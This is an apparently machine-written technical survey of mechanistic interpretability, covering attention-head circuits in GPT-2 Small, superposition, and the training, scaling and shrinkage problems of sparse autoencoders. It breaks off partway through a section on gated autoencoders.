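# Sparse autoencoders in mechanistic interpretability: from attention-head circuits to features

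## Attention-head circuits and what they leave unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by working out what its internal parts do and how they pass results to one another. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate, simpler network that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers, hoping to split them into many small units that each have a recognisable meaning. The first detailed explanations of language models used attention heads as their units instead. Attention heads are components that carry information from one word of a text to a later one. The gaps in those explanations are a large part of why researchers turned to finer units.

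### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a score to every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, and most of the early work studied GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768 and 124 million parameters (*The price of knowing how a network computes*, 2026). It is tiny by present standards, so it is practical to inspect every head by hand.

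The model keeps a vector at each token position, which in GPT-2 Small is 768 numbers long. The vector begins as the embedding, which represents the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time by passing the vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means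 a higher probability.

Each part of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each part contributed. The same linearity means that one could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place in the network for one token. If an activation in the residual stream has readable content, that content lies along directions in the space, but researchers don't know in advance which ones.

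An attention head does two jobs: it chooses which earlier positions to read from, and it copies something from them to the current position. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a matching score. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, then gives the attention pattern. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

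$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The second job uses two further matrices. $W_V$ extracts a "value" from each position, the attention pattern mixes the values, and $W_O$ writes the mixture back into the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The head's four matrices affect its behavior only through two products. $W_Q^T W_K$, the core of the query-key circuit, determines where the head reads, and $W_O W_V$, the core of the output-value circuit, determines what it writes as a result. In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could expand each product into a token-by-token table, though with a vocabulary of about 50,000 each table has some 2.5 billion entries.

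This separation has visible effects. Suppose one head in such a model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value circuit then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. Nothing in the head ties "in" to "mind", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. They also pointed out that an attention layer becomes linear if its attention patterns for a prompt are recorded and held fixed, because its output is then a weighted sum of its inputs.

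### Measuring what a part does

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the head's output affects the model's prediction. To test that, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the prediction changes.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and assigns "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" a logit of 11. The logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one, is 4, so the model favors Paris over Rome by odds of about 55 to 1. Using the difference cancels anything that raises the logits of all city names equally. To test whether a head matters for this answer, researchers can ablate it by setting its output to zero and running the model again. If Paris drops to 12 and Rome stays at 11, the difference shrinks to 1, which shows that the head mattered. Zero is a somewhat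 arbitrary replacement, since later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant background, so researchers often substitute the head's average output over many prompts instead (mean ablation).

Activation patching is a narrower test. Researchers run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", save the head's activation, and insert it into the run on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the logit difference falls from 4 to −2, Rome now has the higher logit, so the head's activation must carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the difference stays at 4, the head may still help in a more general way, such as by signalling that a city should come next, but by this test it does not carry the information that decides between the two cities.

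### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the best-known component this kind of work has found. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the logit of B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, memorised word statistics can't help.

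The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The induction head at the second A has to attend to B, but the token B alone doesn't indicate that A came before it. A "previous token head" in an earlier layer adds this information by copying into each position information about the token just before. The induction head builds its keys partly from this copied information, so the query at the second A matches the key at B's position, and the output-value circuit copies B forward. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer models. They warned that someone who studied only the induction head's attention pattern would miss the earlier head on which it wholly depends.

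Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's predictions improving as the preceding text grows longer. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Later work has added a little causal evidence for larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads reduced accuracy on an artificial sequence task to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and to only somewhat above chance in a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

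### The circuit for indirect objects

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with their connections, that carries out one behaviour. The most thoroughly studied example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences of one type. One of them opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by discarding the name that occurs twice and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the repeated one by an average of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

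Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen target and holds the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, none repeated. They identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

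| Class | Heads | Active at | Reads mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | "Mary" |
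| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | the last token | varies |

The computation starts at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from it to the first "John" and record that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. Induction heads detect the same repetition in two steps. Previous token heads first copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads then use that information to attend from the second "John" to "went". In the standard account, induction heads would then promote "went" as the next word, but in this circuit later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

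The S-inhibition heads act next, suppressing attention to the subject, S. At the last token, they attend to the second "John" and write a signal to the residual stream that changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy whatever they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through each name mover's output-value circuit, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

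Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, a token signal that identifies the repeated name and a positional signal that indicates where that name first occurred. They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were misleading. When the token signal pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. When the positional signal was inverted, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model favoured "John", and when both were inverted it fell to −3.16. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the positional signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, where each signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when inverted. The positional signal therefore has the larger effect, and further patching traced it back to the duplicate token and induction heads.

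The remaining two classes, negative name movers and backup name movers, were unexpected. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they read. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that McDougall and colleagues later identified one of the two negative heads, 10.7, as a copy-suppression head. Backup name movers were found by accident. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, far less than expected, because other heads took over the copying. This is a problem for ablation as a method, since a small effect does not prove that the ablated part was idle.

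### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways, all based on the average logit difference. The first test, faithfulness, checked whether the circuit could still do the task after they mean-ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLP layers running. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the full model's difference. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads scored at least as well.

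The completeness test is harder. It removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares how well the two perform. If the model performs better, it has parts that the circuit lacks. The two performed similarly when the sets were chosen at random or were whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing. The circuit did better on the third test, minimality, where every head made a difference of at least 1% in some setting.

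If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors, and this prediction also held. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

A more recent test shows that the 2022 circuit accounts well for how GPT-2 Small succeeds at the task but poorly for why it sometimes fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) split the prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. On most of the prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues then restored omitted heads at 63 chosen combinations of head and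 position. This raised the share of reproduced errors on fresh prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on the prompts the model answers correctly. The circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method, falling from 0.956 when activations are replaced with averages to 0.644 when they are replaced with those from a three-name sentence.

### What heads could not explain

More heads can repair an incomplete list of heads. Other gaps came from using whole heads as the unit in the first place.

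A label such as "name mover" describes a head's behavior on only one narrow family of sentences. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, looking at the ten autoencoder units most closely tied to each. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single theme, which suggests that about 90% do at least two unrelated tasks. This estimate is rough because it rests on human judgment of a small sample. The paper also checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the circuit above, also copies digits (the 8 in a sequence like "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and helps complete the strings of characters at the end of web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, ablating 10.2 hurt the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in its layer.

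Patching had shown that the positional signal exists, which heads produce it and how strongly it acts, but not what it encodes. Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged. They expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but left this as one of the most interesting questions for later work. Kissane and colleagues later linked the signal to whether the name came before or after "and". The same difficulty applies to heads in general. A head's output in GPT-2 Small is a vector with 64 degrees of freedom, and swapping the whole vector in and out shows only that something in it matters.

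The MLP layers were the largest gap. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the indirect object circuit contains none of them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm to the task. Removing all of them after the first pushed the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model does need them. An attention layer at least comes divided into heads. In an MLP layer the obvious small unit is the neuron, and there were good reasons to hope that neurons would be readable, since each applies its own nonlinear function and so, unlike a coordinate of the residual stream, is a special direction in its space. In practice Elhage and colleagues had little success making sense of them, apart from some near the start of the network that respond to clusters of similar phrases. (How unreadable neurons really are has since become a matter of dispute.)

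### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, or a head that does several unrelated jobs, is polysemantic. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using these overlapping directions, so a single neuron takes part in representing many features.

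Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that partly share its direction appear slightly active too. The smallest case shows why this can be an acceptable tradeoff. A single number can store two features if the first pushes it up and the second pushes it down. When only one is active, the sign shows which, and a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero can read off either. The scheme fails only when both are active, which happens in one text in ten thousand if each occurs independently in one in a hundred. It therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning rarely active, and on a nonlinear readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features become.

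*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce such an arrangement without anyone building it in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features $x$ into a shorter vector, $h = Wx$, and then to recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were often active kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features this way.

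The toy networks prove that superposition can happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that researchers still dispute whether it explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. This is partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which these neurons arise by accident from noise or from the training penalty.

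If the hypothesis is roughly right, though, single meanings correspond to directions in activation space rather than to individual heads or neurons, and nobody knows those directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn them from the activations by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers hope that each direction in the set will stand for one thing, whereas a neuron or a head stands for several.

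## Choosing activations and training a basic autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations at one site in one model, so a researcher must first choose the site. The usual choices in each layer are the output of its attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. The autoencoder's units are called latents. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary.

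A dictionary trained on the residual stream helps show what information the model has available at a given depth, but not where that information came from. If a latent for French text is active after layer 8, the model may have recognised the language in layer 2 and carried the result forward. A dictionary trained on an MLP's output shows what that MLP added at the current token, and one trained on the attention output shows what that layer's heads brought in from earlier tokens. Studying what the S-inhibition heads write in the indirect object circuit therefore requires the attention outputs of layers 7 and 8, since their signal is mixed with everything else in the residual stream.

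Errors also harm the model's predictions more at some sites than at others. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders at all three sites for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, taking the attention outputs just before the heads' output matrix. It then swapped the autoencoder's imperfect copy of each activation into the running model and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The residual-stream autoencoders consistently harmed predictions more than the others, even though they missed about the same share of the variation in their activations. This is probably because each MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of the stream that all later layers read, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the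 newer Gemma 3 models.

Even so, most work on larger models has used the residual stream. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post accompanying the newer release, recommends the residual stream for finding latents connected to a behavioural trait or for steering the model.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose an activation $x$ has $n$ numbers and the autoencoder has $M$ latents, with $M$ several times larger than $n$. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

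$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned constant background, from the activation. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ corresponds to one latent, and its dot product with the remainder measures how well the activation matches what that latent detects. Adding $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers each score, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result is $M$ numbers, $f_1(x)$ to $f_M(x)$, most of which should be zero.

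The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from this list. It multiplies each latent's activity by the latent's direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, and adds the background back in. Its output $\hat{x}$ is never quite right, so the full decomposition needs an error term $\varepsilon(x)$:

$$x = \underbrace{b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

Only active latents contribute to the sum. The autoencoder's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. If the L0 is 50, a researcher can describe a typical activation by about 50 directions and their strengths, plus the error term.

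Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on total activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in activity. (Many later autoencoders limit the number of active latents more directly.) *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the directions need a fixed length because of the L1 penalty. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every activity, halving the penalty without making anything sparser.

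Researchers run the language model over a large body of text with its weights frozen and collect the activations at the chosen site. They feed these to the autoencoder in batches of a few thousand, update its weights by gradient descent, and rescale the directions to length one after each update. Training uses no labels, and the loss doesn't depend on what a latent means or what the language model does with the activation afterwards, so it is informative when a latent turns out to have a readable meaning or a sensible effect on the model's output.

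The encoder is deliberately simple, with one matrix and a ReLU. No efficient general method is known for finding the sparsest combination of dictionary directions that reproduces an activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic algorithms for this problem before choosing an autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself cannot access, whereas this encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

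Cunningham and colleagues simplified the design further by tying the weights, so each latent used the same vector for detection and reconstruction. Later designs mostly let the two differ. In a replication published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). Nanda's explanation is that the detection vector should avoid responding to similar features, while the reconstruction vector should point along the feature itself.

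### Three directions in two dimensions

A toy case shows how this can work with more latents than dimensions. It uses three unit vectors in a plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of any two is −½, and the three sum to zero. The encoder is tied to the decoder, with ReLU and no biases.

| Activation | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
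|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | $2d_1$, exact |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | $½(d_1 + d_2)$, half size |
| $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | zero |

When one direction is active, the other two receive negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero. Without the ReLU, the reconstruction would be $3d_1$, which is 50% too large. When two directions are active, each lowers the other's score, and the reconstruction is half the size it should be. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this, but it would also make the reconstruction twice as large as it should be when only one direction is active. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and no encoder could detect them. The method therefore depends on the model's features being sparse.

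The same example shows why the loss needs a penalty. Because the three directions sum to zero, $2d_1$ equals $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, $4d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3$, and infinitely many other combinations. All of these reproduce the activation perfectly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish between them. The total activities of these three are 2, 5 and 8, so the penalty is lowest for the description with a single active latent. It is an assumption that the language model also uses the sparsest description, and minimizing the loss cannot test it.

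### What the first dictionaries found

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They had a language model describe what activated each latent and scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. By this measure the latents were more interpretable than single coordinates, random directions, or the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation) or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. One latent was active only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the logit of a following "s". They also patched latents on the indirect object task, and needed to change fewer latents than principal components to move the model's output a given distance.

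Bricken and colleagues studied an even smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Its best-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second model, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent.

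This is good evidence that an autoencoder can find a unit that can't be seen by examining neurons one at a time. It is weaker evidence about the typical latent, because Bricken and colleagues picked examples that were easy to check. A program can recognise Arabic characters, but they noted that it would be much harder to write one that recognises a topic such as fantasy games.

Bricken and colleagues expected cost to be the main obstacle to scaling autoencoders to larger models. A dictionary 32 times as wide as GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions has 24,576 latents. Its encoder and decoder matrices have 18,874,368 entries each, and the biases add 25,344, for a total of 37.8 million parameters, or about 30% as many as GPT-2 Small has. One such autoencoder covers one site in one layer, so covering three sites in all 12 layers takes 36 of them, with 1.36 billion parameters in total, eleven times as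 many as the model has. For a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide, Bricken and colleagues calculated 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it might cost more than training the language model.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces sparse autoencoders from toy models in 2022 to Claude 3 and GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the work on Claude 3, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did the work on GPT-4, both in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues observe that these projects used only residual stream activations from a single layer, and that outsiders could do little to build on the work because the models were proprietary.

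### The training text

Most researchers draw the text from the same sources as the language model's training data. The amounts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on about 7 million activations, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion because they found that more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest dictionaries, which had about 16,000 latents, and 16 billion for their widest, which had about a million.

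The order of the data also matters, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations. Training on batches of consecutive tokens would therefore fit the autoencoder to one text at a time. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not test this.

The text limits what the dictionary can contain. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the 8 billion tokens used by Bricken and colleagues, but that is still some 10 million examples. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would appear eight times. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) report in *Decoding Dark Matter* that, at scale, Templeton and colleagues found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops or street intersections. Templeton and colleagues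 estimated that reliably capturing a once-in-a-billion concept might take a dictionary with a billion latents.

Muhamed and colleagues changed the training data instead of the width. They started with an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2B, which had 16,384 latents and was trained on general web text, and a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. Using a search tool that compares texts by meaning, they found 13.9 million tokens of similar material in the web text and trained the autoencoder further on it. As a control, they trained the same autoencoder further on the whole web collection. At equal sparsity, the specialised version did less damage to the model's predictions on physics papers, and also on physics questions and answers in a different format. Its latents promoted a considerably larger share of the words that are rare in physics papers, many of them technical terms. This is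 some evidence that it captures more rare concepts, though weaker than finding latents that track those concepts. Each experiment took under 12 hours on four GPUs.

Another common gap is conversation, which web text represents poorly even though chat-tuned models mostly process it. To fill this gap, McDougall and colleagues further trained their general Gemma 3 autoencoders on the tuned models' own answers to real users' prompts. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of steering, used a mix of about 35% chat, 64% general text and 1% examples of misaligned behaviour, presumably including the last so that the dictionary could learn from them.

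Failing to find a latent for a concept in a trained dictionary therefore does not prove that the model lacks the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several separate explanations for a failed search, including the training data, the site the activations come from, the constraints on the dictionary and the encoder's accuracy.

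### Scale and outliers

Activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, which changes the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity penalty in the loss. If every activation becomes ten times larger, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so at the same $\lambda$ the penalty counts a tenth as much relative to the error. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided all activations at a site by one constant, chosen to make their mean squared length 1. Similar settings then worked across layers and sites, and after training they folded the constant back into the weights.

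A single constant does not help with outliers inside a site. Many language models produce "massive activations", which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLP layers write these values, which cause later heads to attend to those tokens by default. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured their effect in the middle layers of ten models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the residual stream lay along one direction.

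This makes the usual quality score misleading. Researchers often report "variance explained", the share of the activations' variation around their average that the autoencoder reproduces. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders scored 99.96%. But nearly all the content lies outside the dominant direction, in about 0.1% of the variation, and the autoencoders missed a third of that. The outliers also use up capacity. On tokens with massive activations, the autoencoders for three of the models used about 63 of the 64 latents available to them to rebuild the dominant direction.

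The simplest precaution is to leave out the special token that marks the start of a text, as Lieberum and colleagues did, but this doesn't work for every model. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) discarded activations of extreme length during training. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction, so that the language model still receives it. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

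The problem also affects some published autoencoders. For each set, Delisle and Tan compared the reported error, which is the share of all variation that the autoencoders miss, with the share they miss outside the dominant direction. The two were nearly equal for the first Gemma Scope, for Llama Scope (a set for Llama-3.1-8B) and for OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported error. For Qwen-Scope, it was about 99 times as large on unfiltered text, but the two were almost equal after Delisle and Tan dropped the roughly 0.8% of activations with extremely large norms. The Qwen Team did not state its norm cutoff, so anyone using Qwen-Scope has to choose one.

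### Training one's own or using a released set

Researchers studying a popular open-weight model may not need to train an autoencoder. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 at every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat-tuned versions. It has autoencoders for all three sites in every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of roughly 10 or 100. It offers more options at four depths in each model, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

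Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, but it does so at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its autoencoders have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, and six of the seven models are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds autoencoders for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, including ones for the MLP and attention outputs of the two smaller models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes sets released by the interpretability company Goodfire. By 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also listed sets for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

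Few groups could afford to produce collections of this size. The first Gemma Scope used more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. A single activation from Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, so 8 billion activations from one site in one layer fill around 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found it much cheaper to store activations for weeks than to generate them again. Google DeepMind's release announcement for the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

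Training a single autoencoder is a far smaller job. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 latents, using eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion activations take about a day, not counting the time to generate them. Many projects are smaller. The autoencoders in *Your LLM, Your Style* also had 131,072 latents, for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but were trained on only 500 million tokens. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a public library with its default settings to train autoencoders for two small Qwen3 models, and one of these autoencoders had 26,624 latents.

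Training a new autoencoder makes sense when no released one matches the model, site and kind of text under study. If only the text differs, further training of a released autoencoder is often enough. Outsiders can do neither for closed models such as Claude, because both require activations that the companies don't share.

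## Training failures of the early recipes and their repairs

Autoencoders trained with the basic loss, squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, tend to produce reconstructions that are too small and to have many latents that never activate. Most of the newer designs were first developed to fix one or both of these problems. Some of them also let researchers set L0 directly, and later work found that a badly chosen L0 can produce a poor dictionary even when its reconstructions look good.

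### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off latents that aren't needed, but it also lowers the activity of those that are. Take a single latent whose direction is already correct. Let $a$ be the strength at which its feature is really present, and $f$ the activity that the encoder assigns to it, which can't be negative. The loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Its slope with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

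$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this formula gives a negative number, so the best allowed value is zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, every true strength above 0.25 shrinks by 0.25, and smaller ones become zero. A strength of 2 becomes 1.75, 0.5 becomes 0.25, and 0.2 becomes 0. A better encoder or longer training would not help, because these values minimise the loss.

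Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the effect with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ would minimise the squared error. A value of 1 therefore means the reconstructions have the right size on average, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. If the feature in the example always had strength 2, $\gamma$ would be 1.75/2, or 0.875. In ordinary autoencoders $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose.

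A cruder check, which Shu and colleagues list as the L2 ratio, compares the length of the reconstruction with that of the original activation. It can wrongly indicate shrinkage. If an autoencoder has $\gamma = 1$ and its mean squared error is 20% of the activations' mean squared length, its reconstructions have only 80% of that mean squared length, but rescaling them would not reduce the error.

Wright and Sharkey proposed in 2024 to correct shrinkage by training the autoencoder as before and then scaling each latent's activations back up. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a version of this on a one-layer model by freezing an ordinary autoencoder's directions and retraining only a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement from their own design. Apparently the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions, which rescaling cannot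 fix.

### Separating detection from strength

Their own design, the Gated autoencoder, starts from the observation that an encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strongly. The penalty is useful only for the first job, so the design splits them:

$$f_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{1}\left[w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}} > 0\right]}_{\text{active or not}} \times \underbrace{\text{ReLU}\left(s_i\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\right)}_{\text{how strongly}}$$

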